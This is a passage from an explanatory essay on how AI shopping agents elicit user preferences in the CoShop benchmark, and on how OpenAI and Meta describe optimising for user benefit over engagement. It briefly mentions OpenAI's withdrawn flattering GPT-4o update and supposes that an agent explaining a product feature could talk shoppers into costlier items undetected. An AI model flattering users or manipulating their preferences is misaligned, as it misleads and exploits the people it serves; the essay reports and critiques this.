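Specific questions are useless to someone who doesn't know the answer. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of a person buying hiking boots. They know their budget, but may not know what style they like until they see a few pairs, and may never have heard of lug depth, which affects the ground they can safely walk on. Saracay and colleagues use three terms from economics for this:

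- People can state a preference about a *search* feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks.
- They need to see examples before they have a preference about an *experience* feature.
- They need an explanation before they can have one about a *credence* feature.

The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. However, any written answer counted as a preference, and some participants may have typed something just to move on, so these figures don't show that people had formed lasting views.

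Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test in which an AI agent talks with a simulated shopper for up to five turns. The shopper is aware of only a few of its preferences at first and becomes aware of others when the agent asks the right question, shows an example or explains something. The agent then searches a catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. The right answer is an item that a real person bought or rated highly.

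Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it knew all the shopper's preferences from the start, but when it had to talk to the shopper, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when shoppers could answer any question about their preferences, and 27.7% when some preferences required an example or an explanation. No model scored above 56% for clothes, films or books.

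The agents asked many questions but almost never explained anything, even though their instructions included a summary of the theory. GPT-5.2 spent a fifth of its questions confirming things the shopper had already said. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of items with complete ones from the catalogue, its score rose from 36% to 46%. Giving it the shopper's past ratings didn't help. So the agents' main weakness was how they talked to the shopper. Developers can probably improve this, and newer models may already do better.

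CoShop is a harsh test because the shopper must end up with one particular item out of tens of thousands. A different grey jumper counts as a failure even if the real buyer would have liked it just as much. The test also can't detect manipulation. An agent that explains lug depth may be helping someone choose or talking them into a more expensive boot, and either way the person will sincerely say afterwards that they care about lug depth. A developer could check for this by having different agents explain the same feature and seeing whether people reach similar preferences.

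### What developers say they optimise

In August 2025, three months after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign of success. OpenAI also said that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

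These are statements of policy, and OpenAI gave no figures for how often people do what they came for, nor did it explain how it would measure this. It said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. The flattering April update had also done well on that measure.

The statement also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions, much like the pause that Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggests. To learn anything from the reminders, OpenAI would have to compare how people who stopped and people who continued felt about their sessions afterward. The statement includes no such data.

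Meta says in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) that it now uses surveys as well as likes and watch time for Reels, its video feed. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), the question "How well does this video match your interests?" appears at random in the feed, and people answer on a five-point scale. Few people answer surveys, so Meta trains a model to predict how others would answer and uses the predictions to help rank videos.

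Other platforms do something similar. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. According to Milli and colleagues, the group agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in ranking, and that this can make users more likely to stay. Engagement still dominates ranking, partly because platforms have much more data on it.

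Social Media Today reports Meta's claim that its recommendations matched people's true interests 48.3% of the time before the surveys and more than 70% afterwards. Meta also says engagement, retention and satisfaction rose. These are the company's own results, and people may not endorse their interests. Someone who can't stop watching videos of car crashes might truthfully say the videos match their interests, but still wish the feed showed them something else.

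Meta's published measurements for chatbots are mostly about Love reactions. Across ten versions of its chatbot, Meta predicted changes in these reactions quite well, with a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes. New users whose share of Love reactions was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. These measurements don't show whether users would approve of the chatbot on reflection, which Meta would have to ask them directly.
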